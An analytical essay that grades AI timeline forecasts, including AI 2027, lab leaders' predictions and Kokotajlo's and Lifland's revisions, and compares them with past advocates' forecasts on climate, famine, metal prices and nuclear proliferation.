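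The grade depends on which forecast it applies to. The story has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but its writers expected one about a year and a half later, 41 months after publication. Progress at 56% of the story's pace would have matched their expectation.

| Pace compared with the story | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | March 2027 |
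| 75% | November 2027 |
| 65% | March 2028 |
| 56% (what the writers expected) | September 2028 |

By either grade, AI has advanced more slowly than in the story but somewhat faster than its writers privately expected. The calculation assumes a constant ratio, which is doubtful because AI speeds up its own development later in the story. The writers also graded their own work, although publishing an unflattering 65% counts in their favour.

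### What the heads of the labs predicted

Company leaders have made the clearest errors toward "too soon". They also have the most to gain.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | State of play in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI is increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong on any demanding reading |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI almost certainly exceeds all humans combined by 2030 | Undecided |
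| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI is probably developed during Trump's second term | Undecided until January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI is better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | Undecided until 2030 |

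Musk runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave no probability for his claim about 2025, so nobody can measure his error exactly.

Anthropic made a more detailed prediction in a March 2025 submission to the White House. It expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that could match the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone on tasks lasting days or even weeks.

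That deadline is months away. AI has improved enormously since the submission, and Anthropic's prediction seems much closer to the truth than a forecast of stagnation would have been. But METR's May 2026 result for Mythos was about three hours at 80% reliability, which is well short of a week, even allowing for stronger models since. Even the AI Futures Project didn't expect a superhuman AI researcher until sometime in 2027. Anthropic's date is probably somewhat early, but it could still be right.

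*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of its forecasts are for much slower progress than lab leaders have described in their statements about imminent superintelligence. Ordinary industry respondents largely agree with academics, so the leaders are the main exception. Financial incentives could explain this difference, but leaders also see unreleased models, and people convinced that AGI is near are more likely to found a company to build it.

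Demis Hassabis's forecast gives the financial explanation a little more support. In August 2025 he said AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. Like the other three lab heads, he runs a leading lab and sees unreleased models, but his lab belongs to Google and doesn't have to raise money from outside investors. The other three do have to raise money, and they gave earlier dates. However, four people are too few to establish a pattern, and Hassabis's later date may also reflect his demanding definition of AGI.

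### Yudkowsky's bet on the end of the world

Yudkowsky's 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan is another forecast that may prove too early. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's long record of winning bets to postpone the disaster.

The bet is partly a loan, because Yudkowsky got the money 13 years early. If the world survives, he will have paid interest of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Someone who could borrow at 2% above inflation would do better with an ordinary loan due on the same date, however likely he thought doom was, because the end of the world would cancel that debt too. Someone who would otherwise pay more than 5.5% above inflation would gain by accepting Caplan's terms even if he thought doom very unlikely. So Yudkowsky's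 acceptance doesn't show that he thought the chance of doom was at least 50%, even though people often describe the terms as even odds. The small stake and the joke make the bet an even poorer measure of what he believed.

The bet can also never count publicly in Yudkowsky's favour, because if he won, nobody would be left to record it. If he pays Caplan in 2030, it will be fair to count that against the forecast, but the payment won't show that he was wrong about the danger in later decades.

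### From test scores to the date of AGI

Forecasts of test scores have tended to underestimate progress, while failed predictions about AGI have tended to be too early. This is partly because only some AGI forecasts can be checked yet. AGI by any demanding definition hasn't arrived, so every AGI forecast whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2060 is too late. Counting failed forecasts will therefore make people who expect AGI soon look bad until it arrives, even if it arrives next year.

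Forecasting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that someone's AGI timelines are accurate. In the XPT, people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't gave similar forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030, but they disagreed about what high scores would mean. One person might take them as a sign of general intelligence, while another might think AI companies had become good at passing tests. These two people could forecast the scores equally well and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

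Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to extend such track records to distant events. Although 80,000 Hours urges people to work on AI risk, its *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews AGI forecasts from five groups of experts and concludes that none seems especially reliable.

A forecaster can also get a good short-term record without any insight. Suppose two groups know nothing about the individual tests AI will face. One gives a 70% chance to every question about whether AI will pass some test by next year, and the other always gives 30%. In a fast period, when AI passes seven tests out of ten, the first group's average squared error is 0.21 and the second's is 0.37 (lower is better). In a slow period, when AI passes three out of ten, the scores are reversed. AI progress has been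 fast since 2021, so it is hard to tell from forecasts made in those years who understood why progress would be fast and who always expects it to be.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. AI experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Someone who starts out trusting both groups equally would end up 90% in favour of the experts if it happens, but would only drop to 48% if it doesn't, because both groups thought it unlikely.

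## Did the same forecasters move later when evidence called for it?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with others, have stated their median dates for AGI often enough for outsiders to see how they respond to news. Both moved their dates later more than once during 2025, which a forecaster who simply wanted AGI to be near would resist doing.

They forecast two milestones that news reports often confuse. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. They define AGI, a much stronger milestone, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates in the table up to November 2025, and the AGI dates for January 2026, come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The others come from the project's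 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last AGI dates are approximate because the forecasters said only that they had moved them about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | 2030 (for a slightly stronger coder) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
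| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Neither man's median for AGI was 2027 when the scenario came out. In a note added to *AI 2027* that November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one. The mode can come well before the median. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and less in each later year. The forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability reaches 50% only at the end of 2029.

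### Moving later in 2025

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, crediting an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between passing tests and doing real work. He said the argument probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had already shaped his intuitions. By November he was saying "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

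Lifland lengthened his timeline by two years in July, after correcting errors in his model and seeing evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. He added two more years in November because of early results from a new model.

Between the start of 2025 and November, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to 2035. Metaculus's date moved from 2030 to 2033 during the same year. The two men therefore moved about as far as a crowd of volunteers, most of whom presumably had less at stake. This is the best evidence that they didn't resist disappointing news, although the definitions of AGI differ and some of the volunteers may have been following Kokotajlo.

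### Moving earlier again in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizon seemed to be growing faster. They had thought it was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. New models had also stayed on the faster trend.

Part of Kokotajlo's change came from judgement. He had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut this to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that choice alone brings the date forward by about six months. Both authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon, so any bias among lab staff could have affected their forecasts too.

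In August the AI Futures Project said its dates were slightly earlier again. It also began forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, so some of the apparent shortening after April may be due to the new condition. Its forecasters wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing numbers for the model. They had tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen the output of a simpler version.

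The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published a report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development was running roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of that happening by then was less than 4%.

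The forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a stronger milestone than an automated coder, in 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028. Lifland's had been about 2030, according to a post of his that the blogger thezvi quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Their individual estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

### Are the moves balanced?

The table compares the main moves since April 2025. The last column shows how each one changed the remaining wait, using mid-year where the forecaster named only a year.

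| Forecast | Period | Change in date | Remaining wait multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2.5 years later | 2.0 |
| Lifland, AGI | April 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 years later | 1.6 |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | January to April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | 0.6 |
| Lifland, automated coder | January to April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | 0.7 |
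| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | August to November 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | 0.3 |
| Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | August to November 2026 | About 3 years earlier | 0.2 |

The moves in each direction are fairly similar in years, but the November moves are much larger than the others as a share of the time left until the forecast date. That would suggest bias only if the disappointing news of 2025 had been as surprising as METR's result. The authors' model showed how unlikely METR's result was, but nobody seems to have written down beforehand how likely the slower progress of 2025 was.

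A biased forecaster could also move in the right direction but not far enough. A forecaster who reacts fully to news should be about as likely to move later as earlier the next time, whereas one who reacts too little will keep moving in the same direction. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. If each direction were equally likely, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the last three moves matched the first. Before that, Lifland had moved his forecast earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, which would have a one-in-sixteen chance. Both may have reacted too little, Kokotajlo to evidence for later dates and Lifland to evidence for earlier ones.

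A median can also move later as time passes, without any new evidence. Someone who always gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median about three years away. Kokotajlo's median was about 3.2 years away in both April 2025 and April 2026. But between April 2025 and January 2026 he moved his date by two and a half years, and the passing of time would account for only about nine months of that.

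These cases are too few to show whether either man is biased. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, build the same model and persuade each other, so their forecast changes are closer to one record than two independent ones. In a record this short, one unusual event, such as the METR report, can also outweigh everything else.

Two of their earlier changes may have been influenced by something other than evidence. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in 2022, though ChatGPT also came out that year, in November. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and recalls that this was at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. They may have given him good arguments, though he doesn't remember any.

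In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, and he was trying to correct for what he assumed was a bias towards short timelines, or selection for them, among people in AI and AI safety. A year later he said he had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU tests and moved his median to 2050, so forecasters can also go too far in discounting the views of people with a stake.

### Two reports in one month

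But a study OpenAI published later in November found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, using a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's data were richer, because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied.

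Someone who shortened their timeline after METR's report should lengthen it at least a little after OpenAI's. Tadepalli (2026) changed his mind in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, having largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article. He now doubted the estimates of how much AI was helping Anthropic's staff, who had reported in informal polls that it made them up to 12 times faster. He had used a more cautious figure of seven, but calculated that even this would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models instead of using an older one. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

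Tadepalli also thought people's updates were "suspiciously asymmetric", but thezvi thought many of them were overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and asks why people needed that report to believe it.

One good reason is that Anthropic has an interest in the answer. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its confirmation was stronger evidence than another statement from Anthropic would have been. METR isn't entirely detached, though. Mother Jones reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

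### Others who moved later or held out

Many other people in the same circles also lengthened their timelines during 2025 as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, according to Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report (Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours became more sceptical around the start of 2026, then reversed himself about two months later and admitted the misjudgement, according to Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. In October 2026 Jack Clark, who works at an AI lab, moved his most likely date for AI that can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027, citing mathematical results and a new test of research judgement (NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026)). The test covered designing experiments and reading their results, but not choosing which problems to study.

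Safety researchers at Redwood Research publicly rejected a lab's early date and later conceded that they had been too cautious. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood expected events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027. In the later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood researcher reported having expected AI to handle easily checked software tasks about four times longer than those in METR's tests. The real figure seemed to be about 20 times, and the researcher began to expect faster progress that year.

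People can also have good reasons not to change their forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath. But the start-up Mechanize gives such scores less weight than Lifland does, which Epoch considers a crucial difference between them. A disappointing score should therefore change Lifland's date more than Mechanize's, even if neither is biased. Epoch's author didn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much after overestimating progress in 2025.

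### What happened in a larger group

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives a broader comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

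| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, so the gap between them roughly halved. If the experts' interests made them overreact to impressive news, they should have moved further than the superforecasters. But the experts had started higher and may already have expected some of that year's progress. The question is also about AI's importance, so it provides only indirect evidence about timelines. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

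### What moving later costs

Kokotajlo's critics treated his later dates as a defeat. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. He reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus concluded that AGI was not coming during Trump's second term. Kokotajlo's new median of 2030 didn't support that much confidence, since it still left half the probability before then.

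In January, Qubit's Hungarian article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) ("AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed") gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, as did Antena 3. The AI Futures Project complained that several English-language newspapers had compared the scenario's most likely year with a median from the new model, and had mistaken results based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. Readers could easily think Kokotajlo's forecast had moved seven years later, when his AGI median had moved by two and a half.

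The writers had added to the confusion by putting one year in their title, though the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had tried to show what they thought most likely, but that it was debatable whether this meant the median or the mode.

Such ridicule gives forecasters a reason to move their dates later by less than the evidence requires, or to wait until several small changes have added up. Kokotajlo still moved his a little later again in January 2026, two months after Marcus's article. But people mocked for abandoning 2027 also have a motive to welcome evidence that 2027 was right. In the title of the November 2026 update, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "After All". Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry"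 about this, so he also had reasons to hope the evidence was wrong.

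## How did advocates' forecasts fare on climate, population and nuclear risk?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2030, but the dates in earlier warnings about climate change, overpopulation and nuclear weapons passed long ago. Some of those warnings came from technical forecasters, who used a stated method to produce numbers, and others from campaigners, who used predictions to win support for a cause. A few people were both, as many AI safety researchers are.

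### Climate models and global temperature

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten matched, four showed too much warming and three too little. A projection counted as a match if its difference from the observed trend was within the margin of error, so a short or noisy record made matching easier. The projections averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

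A climate modeller has to get two things right: how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases, and how much gas people will emit. To separate them, Hausfather and colleagues divided each projection's warming by its "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by human activity:

$$\text{implied response} = \frac{\text{warming}}{\text{change in forcing}}$$

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The correction matters most for James Hansen, a NASA scientist who warned the US Senate about warming in 1988 and later became a campaigner. The scenario he called perhaps the most plausible overstated warming up to 2017 by about 54%, but forcing also rose 27% faster in that scenario than in reality. Correcting for this difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) reduces the excess to roughly 21%, which is within the margin of error.

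Hansen's politics don't explain his errors well. His team's 1981 paper contains the highest-scoring projection, at 0.93, and another that showed too little warming. William Nordhaus, an economist known for recommending gradual cuts in emissions, projected too much warming in 1977. One of the evaluators worked at the NASA institute that Hansen had led, so the evaluators weren't entirely disinterested, but they published their data and code.

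Several climate modellers in the 1970s were also lucky, because two of their mistakes partly cancelled and their temperature forecasts came out about right. They assumed that the atmosphere would respond to greenhouse gases at once, which gave too much warming, and left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which gave too little.

### Scientists who said too little, and a few who said too much

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists are prone to "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and moderation so highly that they hesitate to publish alarming predictions, and have therefore underestimated some important effects of warming. Their examples include the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Their argument is the closest parallel in another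 field to the claim that AI researchers once gave late dates to look respectable.

But Brysse and colleagues picked cases to illustrate an idea, and Hausfather and colleagues found that projections of global temperature were not consistently too high or too low. When a newspaper article claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, the climate researcher Alexis Berg replied on the fact-checking site Science Feedback that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Scientists could still have been accurate about average temperature and too cautious about ice.

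Some forecasts of Arctic sea ice loss were too slow and others were too fast. In 2007 Julienne Stroeve and her colleagues reported that September ice had shrunk about three times as fast since 1953 as the average climate model showed. The same year, the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski suggested that the Arctic could lose its summer ice by 2013. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice specialist at Cambridge, expected this by 2015 or 2016.

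Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The lowest figure up to 2025 was about 3.4 million, in 2012. Maslowski and Wadhams were experts, but they gave a lot of weight to a few years of very fast decline. The Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists in the XPT also expected too much too soon from climate technology.

Former US vice-president Al Gore made Maslowski's forecast sound more exact. At the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, he said Maslowski's work gave a 75% chance that the Arctic would be ice-free in some summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski told reporters that he would never estimate a likelihood so exactly.

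### Famine and *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and became the best-known campaigner for limiting population growth. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people by most estimates, a few percent of the number he had predicted.

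Ehrlich was roughly right about population. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, a rate that would double it in 35 years. It took a little over 40 years to grow from 3.5 billion to 7 billion. But he was wrong to doubt that farmers could raise crop yields fast enough. India harvested a record wheat crop from new high-yielding varieties the year his book came out.

The United Nations has a much better record on population. In 1958 its demographers projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, about 3% more than the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. They divided each population by age and sex and applied expected birth and death rates to each group. Their errors for individual countries were often larger, but partly cancelled out in the world total.

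This comparison somewhat favors the demographers, because their question was easier. Most of the adults who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, while a famine depends on harvests, prices, wars and what governments do. Ehrlich had a sound population figure but was wrong to infer a catastrophe from it. Going from a forecast of AI test scores to a forecast of AGI requires a similar inference.

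### The bet over five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged Ehrlich to bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if the metals cost less.

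The world's population grew by more than 800 million during those ten years, but the basket's price fell from $1,000 to $423.93 in 1980 money, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference of $576.07.

Simon won clearly, but he was lucky in which decade the bet covered. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later tried the same bet on ten-year periods going back to 1900, and Ehrlich's side would have won more than half of them. Metal prices also depend on things other than scarcity. For example, an international agreement that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

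Opposing advocates can find it hard to agree on a fair test. In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each side preferred the indicators it expected to favour its own view.

### A "certainty" of nuclear explosions

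C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former scientist, made one of the most confident predictions about nuclear weapons in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to American scientists. He said that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most. Within ten years at most, he said, some bombs would be "going off" through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty and said he was speaking "as responsibly as I can".

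Snow's forecast applied only if countries failed to agree to stop nuclear tests and the arms race accelerated, a condition people often leave out. He wanted his audience to support an agreement, and he contrasted the limited risk of signing one with the "certainty" of disaster otherwise.

His condition was then partly met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground, but the world's nuclear stockpile still nearly doubled during the 1960s. China tested its first bomb in 1964. No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war in the ten years after his speech, and none has since. Snow had a good argument that more weapons in more countries would raise the risk, but he had no data showing that one would certainly explode within ten years, which he called a "statistical fact".

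### How many countries would get the bomb?

President John F. Kennedy gave the most famous forecast of the spread of nuclear weapons at a news conference in March 1963. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, quotes him as fearing ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Kennedy also raised the possibility of as many as 25 during the 1970s. There were five declared nuclear powers in 1970, and Israel probably had a bomb too. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

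Kennedy was describing a fear. Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* includes his condition, "unless we are successful", which referred to the test ban negotiations. Like Snow, he was also promoting a treaty.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a more careful forecast a month earlier. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review of six decades of such forecasts, McNamara named eight countries that might build a bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and, almost certainly, Israel did so within that period. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

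McNamara had also estimated how much each country wanted a bomb. He rated China's motivation as high, Israel's as moderate to high, and most of the others' as low or unclear. Kennedy did not make this distinction in public, and Yusuf thinks the omission made independent experts more fearful.

Many forecasters mistook the ability to build a bomb for a plan to build one. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private research group, used measures of industry and technology to identify 12 countries that could produce a few bombs within five years. Only three of them, France, China and India, have ever built any. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that year that every country able to build the bomb had so far done so. But Canada had not, though two other British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged that it had been able to since 1957.

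Beaton also shows how much one dramatic event can change a forecaster's view. In 1962 he and Maddox argued that countries could be persuaded to go without nuclear weapons. Four years later, after China's test, Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, but the actual number was about eight.

### Which nuclear forecasters did worst?

Yusuf concludes that forecasters mostly expected nuclear weapons to spread further and faster than they did, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than US intelligence agencies. That fits the suspicion that people who build their reputations on warning about a danger will exaggerate it. However, the agencies had secret information, which could also explain why their forecasts were more accurate. Yusuf used only declassified US documents and work in English, but his survey is much broader than a list of famous mistakes.

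The agencies made large errors too. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union could deploy up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four by then. The agencies had no public campaign, but an intelligence officer who misses a threat will probably be in more trouble than one who raises a false alarm. Yusuf found no sign that the agencies had adjusted their estimates to please the government.

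Nuclear forecasts were also sometimes much too late. US intelligence estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and repeated that estimate in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. In 1964 China surprised US intelligence by testing a bomb made with enriched uranium, which the CIA had thought China couldn't have ready before 1966. Someone who dismissed every early date as alarmism would have been wrong about the Soviet bomb, the most important case.

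Shared assumptions probably influenced forecasts of nuclear proliferation as much as anyone's interests did. Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers have shared a view of nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", that limits the policies they can imagine. If so, their agreement that the bomb would spread was weaker evidence than it would have been if they had reached that conclusion independently.

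### Did the warnings prevent the disasters?

Defenders of failed warnings often reply that people listened and acted. This can be true, and it can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose a campaigner gives a disaster an 80% chance if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act, while a sceptic gives it 10% in either case. If governments act and nothing happens, both had given that result a 90% chance, so we can't tell from it who was right.

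The reply is strongest when the forecaster recorded the condition beforehand and others can check whether it changed. Hansen published his assumptions about each gas. Much of the excess forcing in his forecast came from methane and halocarbons, a group that includes ozone-damaging chemicals. Governments had begun to restrict those chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, so outsiders can see that emissions of them were lower than he assumed and still test his physics.

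Kennedy could reasonably claim the same defence. Yusuf says that American promises to protect allies discouraged some of them from building their own bombs, and that the forecasts had a lasting influence on US policy up to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The political scientist Mueller, who thinks people have exaggerated the nuclear danger, calls efforts to control proliferation a "modest success". Nobody can know how the 1960s would have gone without the treaties, so the size of their effect remains a matter of judgement.

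Ehrlich can't easily claim that his warning prevented the famines he predicted, because he had said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did. The new wheat was also growing in India before his readers could respond. But earlier worries about hunger encouraged foundations to pay for the plant breeding, so other people's warnings may have helped to prevent the famines.

Warnings can also make things worse. According to Yusuf, inflated estimates of Soviet forces gave new energy to arms control but also helped the American military justify a much larger arsenal than it needed for deterrence. Population fears contributed to a campaign in India between 1975 and 1977 in which officials sterilised millions of people, many under pressure.

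### Is survival evidence that the danger was small?

A second defence is that the forecasters were right about the danger and the world was lucky. Heisbourg, a French security analyst, argues that past proliferation was more dangerous than the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 suggests. This defence is weaker the larger the risk the forecaster claimed. If the chance of a nuclear explosion by accident or in war is $p$ every year, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises.

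| Yearly chance of an explosion | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |

Read generously as a 99% chance of nuclear war within ten years, Snow's "certainty" implies a yearly chance of about 37%. Ten years without nuclear war were about ninety times as likely at a yearly chance of 1%, so they count heavily against his forecast, even allowing for the test ban. But eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%. The absence of nuclear war therefore refutes extreme forecasts but does little to test moderate ones, which could still imply a frightening risk over a century.

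Survivorship bias also limits what anyone can learn from humanity's survival so far about the risk of extinction from AI. People checking the historical record will never find a disaster that killed everyone, however great the danger was. This bias doesn't explain why Snow's forecast failed, because a single bomb going off by accident would have left plenty of witnesses.

### Comparing the records

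| Forecast | Forecasters and their interest | Method | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | Climate scientists, some of whom also campaigned | Physical models with stated emissions | None overall |
| Arctic ice since 1953 | Climate scientists | Physical models | Too little loss |
| Ice-free Arctic by 2013–2016 | A few specialists, and Gore, who wanted faster action | Mostly recent rapid decline | Too early |
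| Famine in the 1970s | Ehrlich, who campaigned for population control | Argument from population growth and food supply | Far too many deaths |
| Metal prices, 1980–1990 | Ehrlich and Simon, both advocates | A bet | Ehrlich too high |
| World population in 2000 | UN demographers, with little stake in the answer | Birth and death rates by age | About 3% too high |
| Nuclear explosions by 1970 | Snow, who wanted a test ban | Argument from general odds | Too alarming |
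| Nuclear states in the 1970s | Kennedy, who wanted a test ban | Stated fear, with no published method | Too many |
| Spread of the bomb | Intelligence agencies, which risked blame for missing a threat | Technical ability, with some attention to motives | Usually too many, but too late for the Soviet Union |

The advocates made their worst errors when they predicted a dramatic event, argued in words rather than with a quantitative model, and had nobody tracking their accuracy. The table can't show that their interests caused those errors, because the most committed advocates also used the loosest methods and tackled some of the hardest questions. Hansen, who was also an advocate, forecast fairly well when he put his assumptions into a physical model. Intelligence agencies had no cause to promote in public, yet they still overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread.

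These cases aren't a random sample either. People remember Ehrlich and Snow because they were very confident and very wrong, while campaigners who were roughly right get less attention. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and Rowland campaigned for a ban. The hole that scientists reported over Antarctica in 1985 was far worse than anyone had forecast. To measure how often advocates exaggerate, someone would have to collect all the dated warnings in a field, including the dull ones, before checking which came true.

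The AI Futures Project doesn't fit neatly into any row. Its forecasters want governments to act, as Snow and Kennedy did, but they also publish probabilities and a model, and grade some of their own predictions. Their model has much less evidence behind it than Hansen's. Physicists could test in a laboratory how gases absorb heat, but nobody has yet measured how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers.
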